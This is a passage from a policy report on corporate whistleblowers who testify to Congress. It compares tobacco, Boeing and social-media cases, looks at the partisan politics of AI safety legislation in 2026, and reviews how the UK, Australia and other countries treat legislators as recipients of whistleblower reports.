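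Wigand stopped contacting the company and began secretly helping the FDA that May. He visited its offices under assumed names and taught its staff about cigarette design and tobacco chemistry. In November 1995 he testified under oath in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. *The Wall Street Journal* published the transcript in January 1996, and CBS broadcast its interview with him the following month. According to Frontline's *anatomy of a decision*, CBS had delayed the interview because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for interfering with his secrecy agreement.

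Brown & Williamson sued Wigand and circulated a 500-page dossier attacking his reputation. It dropped the case in June 1997 only after state attorneys general threatened to leave settlement talks with the industry. Wigand told the House in 2007 that no whistleblower law had protected him, and that he would have come forward sooner if one had.

### From the 1994 hearings to the 2009 law

Members of Congress asked the Justice Department in May 1994 to examine whether the tobacco industry had committed crimes. Prosecutors considered charging the executives with perjury but dropped the idea because the men had sworn only that they did not "believe" nicotine was addictive, Frontline reported. The contrast between their testimony and the industry's own research still damaged the companies. In January 1998, tobacco executives told Congress that nicotine was addictive under current definitions, according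 to a Frontline timeline.

The states' lawsuits put direct financial pressure on the companies. Mississippi filed the first one in May 1994, less than a month after DeNoble testified, but its lawyers had already been planning the case. They sought to recover the public cost of treating sick smokers, which weakened the industry's usual defense that smokers had chosen to take the risk. Frontline noted that tobacco companies had won every case in the previous 40 years.

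In June 1997 the tobacco companies and the states agreed on a $368.5 billion deal. It depended on legislation, which failed in the Senate a year later. In November 1998 the four largest companies reached a smaller settlement with 46 states. According to Duke University Libraries' *Master Settlement Agreement, 1998*, they agreed to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising, including a ban on targeting people under 18.

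Several things made this settlement possible, including the evidence of DeNoble and Wigand, the leaked Brown & Williamson papers that two members of Congress had refused to surrender, and records that states obtained through their own lawsuits. No one can say how much the April 1994 testimony contributed, but it was more valuable because state lawyers could use what Congress had uncovered.

The federal law took much longer. Waxman lost his chairmanship when Republicans took control of the House in January 1995. That July he spoke about tobacco during an hour of House floor time reserved for the minority leader's designee. A week later he compared newly released Philip Morris documents with Campbell's testimony, according to the Congressional Record (1995). Under the Speech or Debate Clause, he could keep releasing evidence this way without a committee.

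The FDA, which had taken an affidavit from DeNoble, claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had not given it that authority. Congress granted the authority in June 2009 through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which Waxman sponsored. By then Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency, Waxman chaired the full committee responsible for health, and Philip Morris supported regulation. DeNoble's evidence had helped make the case for regulation, but the law took 15 years and a change in the industry's political position to pass.

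### Pierson and the 737 MAX

Edward Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington. In June 2018 he recommended that the head of the 737 program temporarily stop production. He believed exhausted workers, late parts and pressure to meet the schedule were making mistakes more likely. Pierson retired later that year.

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, and in December Pierson took his concerns to Boeing's chief executive. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. FlightGlobal reported that Pierson or his lawyer then contacted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accident investigators and the transportation secretary.

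The House Transportation Committee was already investigating the plane when Pierson testified in December 2019, at its fifth hearing on the subject. It had begun work three days after the second crash, according to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen (2019), the Democrats who led the committee and its aviation subcommittee. *Statement of Edward F. Pierson before the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee* (2019) describes the "alarming state" of the factory in 2018. Boeing said there was no basis for linking his concerns to the crashes.

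A government document revealed at the same hearing was at least as important. A December 2018 FAA analysis had predicted more than 15 further fatal MAX crashes over the aircraft's lifetime, according to KVIA's *Whistleblower testifies that Boeing ignored pleas to shut down 737 MAX production*. The FAA still let the planes keep flying until the second crash. Pierson could describe what he saw in the factory, but the committee needed the FAA's records to show what the agency had known.

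Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems and strengthens the agency's control over company employees who approve designs on its behalf. These provisions mainly respond to the flight-control software that repeatedly pushed down the noses of both planes. Pierson had spoken mostly about manufacturing, so the law can't be credited directly to his testimony. But the law also extended aviation whistleblower protections to employees of aircraft manufacturers, a provision that closely fits his case.

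Later events supported Pierson's general warning better than his theory about the crashes. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because the plane had left the Renton factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. In written testimony that April, Pierson (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that dangerous manufacturing conditions continued. However, investigators had traced the Lion Air plane's faulty sensor to a repair shop, not to the factory.

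### Salehpour and the limits of an unconfirmed claim

Sam Salehpour testified at the same April 2024 hearing while still a quality engineer at Boeing. He said Boeing had taken shortcuts when joining sections of its 787s, which put too much stress on the joints and could shorten the planes' lives. His lawyers said the problem affected more than 1,000 planes. He also said he had seen people jump on parts of the 777 to make them line up, WSB-TV reported.

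Salehpour had raised his concerns inside Boeing for three years and said he was "frankly" told to shut up (Rogelberg 2024, *Boeing whistleblower says he was told ‘frankly, to shut up’*). He also alleged that he was threatened and excluded from meetings. Boeing called his claims about the 787's structure false. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *In the wake of high-profile near misses, senators ask*, Boeing's engineers said neither tests nor inspections of planes up to 12 years old had found fatigue in the composite panels, and they disputed the account of workers jumping on the 777.

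Fortune (2024) reported that the FAA had been investigating Salehpour's allegations since February, but no public finding confirms his central claim. In May 2024 the agency opened a separate investigation into whether Boeing had skipped some 787 inspections and recorded them as complete, but that investigation does not prove that he was right about the joints. There was already some reason to take the subject seriously, because Boeing had stopped delivering most 787s for more than a year from 2021 while it dealt with gaps between fuselage sections.

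The Senate inquiry was more successful at attracting other witnesses, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024) shows. Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at Renton, alleged that the 737 program had lost hundreds of defective parts and that managers had told staff to delete the records. He had already used Boeing's internal reporting system but, by his account, months passed before his report went to the managers he was complaining about.

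The subcommittee also published FAA evidence that supported an earlier whistleblower, John Barnett. After he complained in 2017, the agency found that Boeing had lost track of 53 defective parts at its South Carolina factory. The finding was stronger evidence than another allegation, but it had done little for Barnett, who died by suicide in March 2024, during a deposition in his long-running retaliation case.

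Senators questioned the head of the FAA at the inquiry's third hearing, in September 2024. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that documents it had obtained showed Boeing staff still felt pressure to put speed ahead of quality. The FAA had limited production of the 737 MAX in January, before Salehpour testified, in response to the Alaska Airlines accident. The hearings kept attention on a problem that the FAA could already act on without a new law.

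### Technology companies and the Kids Online Safety Act

#### Frances Haugen

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook until May 2021, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal material and gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*. Her lawyers filed complaints with the SEC and gave redacted documents to Congress. On 5 October 2021, she told a Senate consumer protection subcommittee that the company knew its products could harm teenagers and had put profit ahead of fixing those products.

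According to one internal slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on most of the issues it had studied, more struggling teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The company also pointed out that Haugen had not worked on child safety. These objections limit what the slide proves, but the documents let senators argue with Facebook about its own research instead of relying on Haugen's memory.

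Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram after the newspaper reports but before she testified. The main legislative response was the Kids Online Safety Act, which Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who led the subcommittee, introduced in February 2022. It would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors.

#### Peiter Zatko

Peiter Zatko testified to the Senate in September 2022, eight months after Twitter fired him. He said about half of the company's staff had access to sensitive user data and that Twitter did not know where much of its data was or why it had collected it. He had already complained to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was inaccurate.

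Elon Musk bought Twitter six weeks after the hearing, and many of the executives Zatko had criticized left. A broad data privacy bill had cleared a House committee that summer but never reached a floor vote. In 2023, Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren proposed a federal agency to license and oversee the largest technology platforms, but their bill did not advance either.

#### Arturo Béjar and the Meta researchers

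Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook who later advised Instagram, had better evidence about how often teenagers experienced harm. In a company survey, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. He emailed these concerns to Mark Zuckerberg on the day Haugen testified. In November 2023 he described them to the Senate subcommittee that heard from former AI company insiders ten months later. Meta said it had introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their parents.

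In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to the same subcommittee about virtual reality. They said Meta had discouraged research that might show harm to children. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a boy said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, and Sattizahn alleged that a manager ordered researchers to delete the evidence. Meta rejected the accusations and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since 2022, including work on young people's safety.

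If the researchers are right, their testimony shows that asking a company for its safety research is not enough, because a committee cannot subpoena a study that managers prevented or an interview that staff deleted. An insider may be the only person who can explain why the evidence does not exist. The same problem could arise if an AI company stopped testing for a dangerous ability after an alarming early result.

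#### What happened to the bill

The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91–3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but the House did not vote on it before the end of that Congress. Civil liberties groups argued that the bill's duty to prevent harm would lead platforms to remove lawful speech, and some House Republicans shared this concern. Blumenthal and Blackburn reintroduced the bill in May 2025. In December 2025 a House subcommittee approved a weaker version without that duty.

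No confirmed report shows that either version had become law by early December 2026. Any version still pending will lapse when this Congress ends, more than five years after Haugen's testimony.

The states moved faster than Congress. A group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, a month after Haugen testified, and 41 states and the District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023. As with tobacco, an insider's evidence may prove more effective through state lawsuits than through Congress.

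### What separated the cases that led to law

Good documents helped witnesses in every industry, but differences in documentation do not explain which testimony led to legislation. Haugen brought far more documents than Pierson did. Documents make it harder for a company to deny what it knew, but lawmakers still have to agree on what the law should require. Many senators accepted Haugen's account of teenage distress, yet lawmakers disagreed about how to regulate platforms without restricting speech.

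Change was much easier in aviation because the FAA already approved aircraft designs, so Congress could correct specific weaknesses in a system that Boeing and both parties accepted. Tobacco and social media needed a new kind of regulation. AI developers are in a similar position to social media companies, because no federal agency has to approve their models before release. Even if an insider who revealed the explosives test persuaded Congress that the model was dangerous, Congress might still argue for years over who should regulate such models and how.

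A crisis also creates a deadline. After the second MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the plane, and Boeing could not sell it normally until they were satisfied. Cigarettes killed far more people, about 400,000 Americans a year in the early 1990s, but no company had to stop selling them. The number of victims may therefore matter less than whether an event interrupts business and has an obvious cause.

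Persistence by legislators was necessary in the slower cases but not always enough. Waxman worked on tobacco regulation through 12 years in the minority and was in a position to pass a bill when his party regained power. Blumenthal and Blackburn have also persisted, but mostly in the Senate. An insider who brings evidence to a Senate committee may also need to find an equally committed sponsor in the House, or the legislation can stall there.

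These explanations are plausible, but a handful of cases is too few to determine which factor mattered most. In the 737 MAX case, aviation had a crisis, a strong regulator and a determined committee all at once, so we can't separate their effects.

### What research can add

The broader evidence on corporate whistleblowers is mostly about fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, the SEC 7% and auditors 10%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost significant responsibilities. These results suggest that insiders often find fraud that official monitors miss, and that exposing it seriously harms their careers.

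In a 2018 study, Andrew Call and colleagues compared federal enforcement actions over false financial reports. When whistleblowers were involved, penalties were larger, executives received longer prison sentences and regulators began proceedings sooner. This is encouraging for insiders who bring evidence of a crime to an agency. But employees may be more likely to report the most serious frauds, which could partly explain the stronger results.

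Neither study measured what testimony to Congress achieves. To do that, researchers would have to compare similar problems that Congress investigated with and without an insider, and no such study appears to exist. They would also need a fair measure of success. Only about 2% of the bills introduced in a typical recent Congress become law, so a bill's failure is weak evidence that the testimony behind it was useless. The testimony may still have led to a lawsuit, a change in a product or a second whistleblower.

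The famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember DeNoble and Haugen because a committee gave them a public hearing and the press covered it. Comparisons of hearings leave out the engineer whose email to a congressional office went unanswered, or who signed a settlement and stayed silent. Since nobody counts the disclosures Congress receives, nobody can calculate how often an insider who contacts it gets even as far as Salehpour did.

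## Whether political recipients help or politicize safety warnings

Even an insider who gets a public hearing is giving the warning to politicians who need to win elections. Critics think this undermines safety warnings, while defenders think it is why Congress sometimes acts on warnings when officials do not.

### The two positions

Defenders first point to Congress's independence from the president. A president who favors AI companies can fire many agency heads for pursuing the engineer's warning about the explosives test, but cannot fire a senator. Congress can also act on a danger that breaks no law, while an agency could usually do little. If one office ignores the engineer, another committee or the other party may listen. Members' self-interest can help too. Kriner and Schickler (2014) argue in *Investigating the President* that investigations bring publicity to the members who lead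 them, so personal ambition motivates work that strengthens Congress as a whole.

Critics reply that a member's ambition also affects what happens to the warning. A member can publicize the 72% result, leave out the innocent explanations and wait until the week before an election. Once the engineer has appeared with a Democrat at a press conference, Republicans may treat the test result as a Democratic talking point and, at worst, feel obliged to reject it even if the warning is true. Visiting Republican offices later will not undo that. The inquiry may also end if the member loses a chairmanship or retires, whereas an agency's career staff would still have the file.

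### When Congress investigates

The critics have good evidence that party control affects how much Congress investigates. In LegBranch's *Who polices the administrative state?* (2018), the political scientist Kenneth Lowande cites research covering 1898 to 2014 that found 44 more days of investigations when different parties controlled the House and the presidency than when one party held both. Lowande and a colleague found no such difference in the Senate until voters began electing senators directly, which suggests that campaigning helps cause the difference.

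*How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) covers four years in which Democrats held the House, two under Donald Trump and then two under Joe Biden. House committees held 405 hearings to oversee the executive branch in the Trump years and 323 in the Biden years. They also sent about three times as many oversight letters under Trump, though the pandemic probably inflated that number by keeping members from meeting. The political scientist David Parker attributes such differences to majorities protecting their party's brand. But MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found that under unified government, committees held hearings on agencies that shared their outlook, apparently to improve policy rather than to embarrass anyone.

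All this research concerns oversight of the executive branch, and Reynolds and Maehr expressly left out inquiries into private companies. It applies to an AI company mainly if lawmakers see the company as the president's ally, and by late 2026 they had some reason to. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on model safety (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Industry leaders were nonetheless bracing for a Democratic Congress (Gold, 2026, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*). An engineer at one of these companies may therefore find the new committee chairs eager to investigate in 2027, partly for reasons unrelated to the strength of the engineer's evidence.

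Lowande's own study is more encouraging. He collected about 50,000 contacts between individual members and 16 agencies from 2007 to 2011, which spanned the change from George W. Bush to Barack Obama. Partisanship did not seem to drive these contacts, since Republicans did not pursue agencies that moved left under Obama. Members were more likely to contact an agency if they sat on the committee that oversaw it or if its programs performed poorly. Lowande suspects that members have less reason to grandstand when few people will know what they did, though he calls this a "hunch". If he is right, the engineer may get a fairer reception in a private meeting than at a hearing, but the company will face less pressure to answer.

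### How people judge the messenger

A committee can make an accusation more believable. Kriner and Schickler counted 3,507 hearings on alleged executive misconduct between 1953 and 2006, and found that presidents' approval ratings fell as these hearings increased. Hearings on more routine oversight had no such effect. In a survey experiment, the same charges damaged the president more when they came from a congressional committee than when no congressional source was named. An AI company insider could gain similar credibility from a committee, although nobody appears to have tested this with accusations against a company.

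It also matters who in Congress is speaking. Harvard political scientist Matthew Baum and a co-author found, using an experiment and a national survey on the Iraq War, that statements that hurt the speaker's own party moved opinion more than statements that did the speaker no harm. By this reasoning, a Republican who criticizes companies that a Republican president has praised will persuade more people than a Democrat who uses the same words.

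Fewer experiments deal with whistleblowers themselves. Duncan, Perryman and Shaughnessy (2021), in *Same Scandal, Different Standards*, showed 591 people news reports about a whistleblower scandal. The participants' ideology, together with the publisher and the target of the accusation, affected which details they thought journalists should reveal. That might explain why partisans demand a whistleblower's name in one case and defend anonymity in another, but the study didn't measure whether participants believed the accusation.

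Research on other kinds of accusations has found mixed evidence of partisan bias. *Partisan Bias in Responses to Sexual Misconduct Allegations Against Male Politicians* reports two studies. In the larger one, with 602 participants, Republicans judged allegations differently depending on the accused politician's party, and Democrats did not. The smaller study found no clear partisan bias in either group.

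Strong evidence can overcome party loyalty. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used a national survey that happened to be under way in Britain when a video emerged in the "Partygate" scandal over government gatherings during the pandemic. After the video emerged, even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower. Onishi concludes that partisans make fewer excuses when the misconduct is severe, the evidence is clear and the responsibility is obvious. The company's own test records would come much closer to that standard than the engineer's memory of them.

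Americans of both parties also support whistleblowers in general. The National Whistleblower Center's *Marist Poll* (2020) reports that 81% of likely voters wanted Congress to prioritize stronger protection for people who report corporate fraud. A whistleblower news outlet commissioned the poll, conducted seven months after the Senate acquitted Trump in his first impeachment trial. The center concluded that the impeachment fight had not affected support for whistleblower protection, but a single poll cannot show whether opinion changed. People who support whistleblowers in general may still disbelieve one who accuses their own side.

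### The FBI and IRS whistleblowers of 2023

Two disputes in 2023 show how differently the parties can judge the same people. That May, three current and former FBI employees testified to a House subcommittee that Republicans had created to investigate the "weaponization" of the federal government. They said the bureau had suspended their security clearances because they had spoken up, and that the suspensions had left them without pay. One, Steve Friend, had refused to help arrest a January 6 suspect because he objected to using a SWAT team. Another, Marcus Allen, had sent colleagues material that questioned official accounts of the Capitol attack.

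Republicans praised the men as whistleblowers. Democrats said the men were not whistleblowers because they had not reported the kind of wrongdoing the law covers. Democrats also pointed out that Friend had accepted $5,000 from Kash Patel, an ally of Trump, and complained that Republicans had withheld Allen's earlier testimony from them. The day before the hearing, the FBI told the subcommittee that it had revoked Friend's and Allen's clearances on security grounds. In 2024 the bureau restored Allen's clearance and agreed to give him 27 months of back pay. That outcome supports Allen's complaint about his own treatment, but not the broader claim that the bureau was persecuting conservatives.

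The other dispute concerned the tax investigation of Hunter Biden, the president's son. Two Internal Revenue Service (IRS) investigators, Gary Shapley and Joseph Ziegler, told the House Ways and Means Committee that Justice Department officials had slowed the case. Republicans on the committee voted to publish their testimony over Democratic objections. Democrats answered that investigators and prosecutors often disagree. They added that the prosecutor in charge, David Weiss, was a Trump appointee and denied that anyone had blocked him. Ziegler testified at a later hearing that he was a Democrat, but this did not change the party's response.

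Hunter Biden pleaded guilty to nine tax charges in September 2024, and his father pardoned him that December. The plea supported the investigators' view that the case was serious, but did not settle whether politics had delayed the case. In 2025 the Trump administration promoted both investigators, and Shapley briefly ran the IRS. People who had distrusted them could then see them as partisans who had been rewarded, even though their evidence had not changed.

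The parties had taken the opposite sides in 2019, when an unnamed intelligence official's complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Democrats defended that whistleblower, while Trump and some Republicans demanded the person's name. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley was an exception, defending the 2019 whistleblower's right to protection and later supporting the IRS investigators. An insider choosing an office can look for this kind of record, because a member who has defended a whistleblower whose complaint hurt their own party is less likely to care which party a warning hurts.

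These cases were unusually partisan because each accusation directly concerned a president, his family or his supporters. A misreported explosives test doesn't involve any of them, but it could still become partisan if politicians began to treat concern about AI as a sign of party loyalty.

### How partisan AI safety had become by late 2026

Democrats generally want heavier regulation of AI, but lawmakers disagree widely within each party, according to Touchberry (2026) in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*.

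Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have worked together on AI since 2023, under both Democratic and Republican Senate majorities. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was introduced with three sponsors from each party. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced models, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They wrote in their letter, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran had a bill to require a "kill switch" that would let humans shut down an AI system.

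Members of both parties also questioned OpenAI that month, but often separately. ABC News reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen each sent their own letter on the same day. A joint letter would have been harder for the company to dismiss as partisan.

By contrast, all 20 signers of the October letter about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers were Democrats, and they sent it five days before the midterm elections. It is not publicly known whether they invited Republicans to sign or whether the researchers wanted a letter. The company's defenders can now describe the dismissals as a Democratic cause, so insiders can become identified with a party even if they never approached one.

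#### President Trump's position

Trump did the most to make the subject partisan. On 14 September he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Five days later he blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for rising concern about data centers and AI risk, according to Lau and colleagues.

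His position then softened. The accord he signed on 29 September said it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Reuters reported that he said in early November, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

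Some of the president's allies distrust warnings because of who gives them. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing and other rules in November, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported, meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. That suspicion is reasonable when a market leader asks for regulation, but much less so when an engineer exposes their employer's misleading report, because the disclosure hurts the company.

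Critics may still look for a selfish motive. *Motive Attributions Shape Judgments of Whistleblowers' Moral Characters* (2025) argues that people see whistleblowers as heroes or traitors depending on what they think motivated the disclosure. An engineer who owns shares in the company, or has taken a job with a rival or an advocacy group, should tell congressional staff so at the start. Friend's $5,000 became a bigger problem because it was his opponents who publicized it.

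#### The two blocked bills

Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills in September 2026, including one from a fellow Republican. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. The bill would have required a kill switch in advanced models, controlled by the companies. Kennedy feared that a self-improving model might escape human control.

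Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that such an open-ended rule could reach search engines and medical software, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay. WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that the next day Paul called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor.

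Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried the same procedure on 29 September with a broader bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the board access at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for imminent threats to national security. Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible. His co-sponsor Brian Schatz doubted that companies preparing to go public would put safety ahead of profit unless the law required it, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

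Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, blocked Warner's bill. He said he shared the safety concern but thought the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and described AI as a race with China. The next day he blocked a bill by fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

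One senator can defeat a request for unanimous consent, so these objections are weak evidence of how Republicans would have voted. Kennedy's assessment that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to act is stronger evidence. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering American innovation and did not commit to any legislation. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the pre-election recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards.

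Cruz had also been negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The Senate negotiators' draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the two senators had reached a standstill by late September.

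Most of these senators accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they disagreed about who should judge a model, how much power that body should have and what should happen to state law. The explosives test could help them see why someone should check a company's safety report, but not whether that should be the Commerce Department or a judge.

### Ways to keep a warning from becoming partisan

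#### Meeting both parties' staff together

The engineer's lawyer can offer the majority and minority staff of one committee a joint meeting and give both the same written summary. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations has long let both parties' staff share documents and attend interviews. When both staffs hear the same account, neither can easily publicize only part of it, and the committee is more likely to keep pursuing the case after a change of majority. Democrats would have had less reason to object in 2023 if they had seen Allen's testimony at the same time as Republicans.

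A joint meeting takes longer to arrange and roughly doubles the number of people who could reveal the engineer's name. The risk is greater if one party is close to the company. A frightened engineer could start with one trusted office and get its written agreement to bring in the other party before publishing anything. This keeps the name private for longer, but the second party may resent being brought in late. Support from both parties does not guarantee a law. The Democratic and Republican leaders of the subcommittee that heard Frances Haugen's testimony supported her, but their children's safety bill stalled.

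#### Choosing a committee over a single member

A committee's files and professional staff can outlast any one member's interest, and the minority can challenge a misleading account. But a committee may need weeks to agree on its questions, while a single senator can send a letter the same day. Going to a committee may also expose the evidence to more people. An engineer who fears that a model will cause harm within days may reasonably go to a single member first and let that office take the case to a committee.

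#### Sending the same report to an agency

A report to an agency creates a record outside Congress and makes it harder to claim that the engineer only wanted a political fight. Sending it takes little extra time, but it gives more people a chance to expose the source, and prosecutors may ask a committee to wait while they investigate. Federal agencies also answer to a president who has sided with the industry, so they are not always neutral. A state attorney general may be more independent of the White House, although most attorneys general are elected politicians too.

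#### Separating facts from policy requests

The engineer can put the evidence in one document and any proposals for new law in another. The first might contain only the two test results and a note of which one the company published. Cruz and Warner could both use it. If it also included a proposal for a federal licensing board, Cruz might reject all of it as an argument for Warner's bill.

Giving staff the facts before recommending policy causes almost no delay or loss of secrecy, but it means insiders must hold back their policy views when they have the most attention, and some will not want to. Daniel Kokotajlo used his Senate testimony to propose limits on AI research, and a former researcher's view on that is useful to lawmakers. But he was offering expert judgment more than new evidence. An engineer with a disputed test result has more to lose by combining evidence with policy proposals,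 and can still answer policy questions once staff have checked the facts.

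## Countries where legislators are designated recipients, and countries that exclude them

Countries outside the United States disagree on whether legislators should receive whistleblowers' reports. British law protects a worker who goes straight to a member of the House of Commons. Australian law requires the worker to report to a regulator first. New Zealand's whistleblower law explicitly excludes members of Parliament as recipients.

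| Place | Politicians who may receive a report | Conditions | Duty to act | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Any member of the House of Commons or the Scottish Parliament | Reasonable belief that the report is substantially true, in the public interest and on a listed subject | None | None in the whistleblower law |
| Australia (private companies) | Any federal, state or territory legislator | An earlier report to a regulator, written notice, and either 90 days without action or an imminent danger | None | Revealing the whistleblower's identity is usually a crime |
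| South Korea | Members of the National Assembly | An actual or likely violation of a listed law | Send the report to a body that can investigate | Revealing the whistleblower's identity without consent is a crime |
| New Zealand | Ministers, but not other MPs | An earlier report that the first recipient did not handle properly | None stated for ministers | A duty on employers and authorities, but not clearly on ministers |
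| European Union | Elected officials, on the same terms as the public | Usually an earlier report to an authority that did not act | None | Rules written for companies and authorities |
| Ireland | Ministers, from workers at public bodies | An earlier report without proper follow-up, a complicit head of the body, or an imminent danger | Send the report to a commissioner within 10 days | The recipient must protect the worker's identity, with exceptions |

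### The United Kingdom

The *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects workers who report to a "prescribed person", a body or individual that the government has listed for a particular subject. Most are regulators. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2014* added members of the House of Commons (MPs) to the list from 6 April 2014. Unlike a regulator, which can receive reports only on its own subjects, an MP can receive them on every subject in the list. Blueprint for Free Speech's *UK Parliament can now receive whistleblower disclosures* notes that no earlier recipient had such a wide remit. Members of the Scottish Parliament gained the same status in December 2022, but members of the House of Lords still do not have it.

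The UK government added MPs to the list of prescribed recipients for whistleblowers' reports because, according to the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2014* (2014), MPs were often well placed to speak to regulators on a whistleblower's behalf. The department called the change "incremental" because the law already protected some reports to MPs, such as those from workers with a good reason for not telling their employer. The idea came from a bill by the MP David Davis, and the government did not consult on it specifically.

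A worker does not have to tell the employer first. Official guidance published in April 2026, *Whistleblowing*, says the worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest and shows one of several kinds of wrongdoing. One of these is danger to someone's health or safety, even if no law is broken. The worker must also reasonably believe that the subject falls within the recipient's remit and that the information is substantially true.

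The law does not specify what an MP should do next. In Parallel Parliament's *Draft Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) (Amendment) Regulations 2022 Debate* (2022), the minister Kevin Hollinrake said the government expected MPs to contact the relevant regulator rather than handle the matter themselves. He admitted he had been "a little confused" about what to do with the disclosures he had received. Meg Hillier, a Labour MP, suspected that many of her colleagues did not know they were on the list, and warned that staff would find it hard to recognize a true whistleblower. Staff are not on the list, so a British worker who phones an MP's office faces the same doubt as an American who phones a senator's aide.

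Winning a case can also be harder than under the American contributing-factor standard. A worker who claims unfair dismissal must show that the disclosure was the only or main reason for the dismissal, though a less strict test applies to lesser harms. But compensation has no upper limit, and any part of an agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure is void.

Nobody knows how often workers use this route. Prescribed persons received more than 50,000 disclosures in 2020–21, according to Hollinrake, but *The Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2017) exempt MPs from the annual reports that most other recipients must publish. The government exempted MPs on the grounds that they have no regulatory function. Without these reports, Parliament cannot tell whether adding MPs to the list has worked.

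### Australia

Australia treats legislators as a second resort, on the same terms as journalists. Section 1317AAD of the *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII, 2001) offers two routes, and both begin with a report to a regulator, usually the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) or the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers.

To make a "public interest disclosure", the worker must then wait at least 90 days. The worker must have no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is acting on the problem, and reasonable grounds to believe that telling a legislator or journalist would serve the public interest. After the 90 days, the worker must notify the regulator in writing, identifying the first report and stating an intention to make the second.

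An "emergency disclosure" has no waiting period. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information concerns a "substantial and imminent danger" to health, safety or the natural environment, and must still first report to the regulator and give notice. On either route, the worker may reveal only as much as the recipient needs to understand the problem. An engineer who sent an MP the complete explosives report, including the model's instructions, would probably lose protection.

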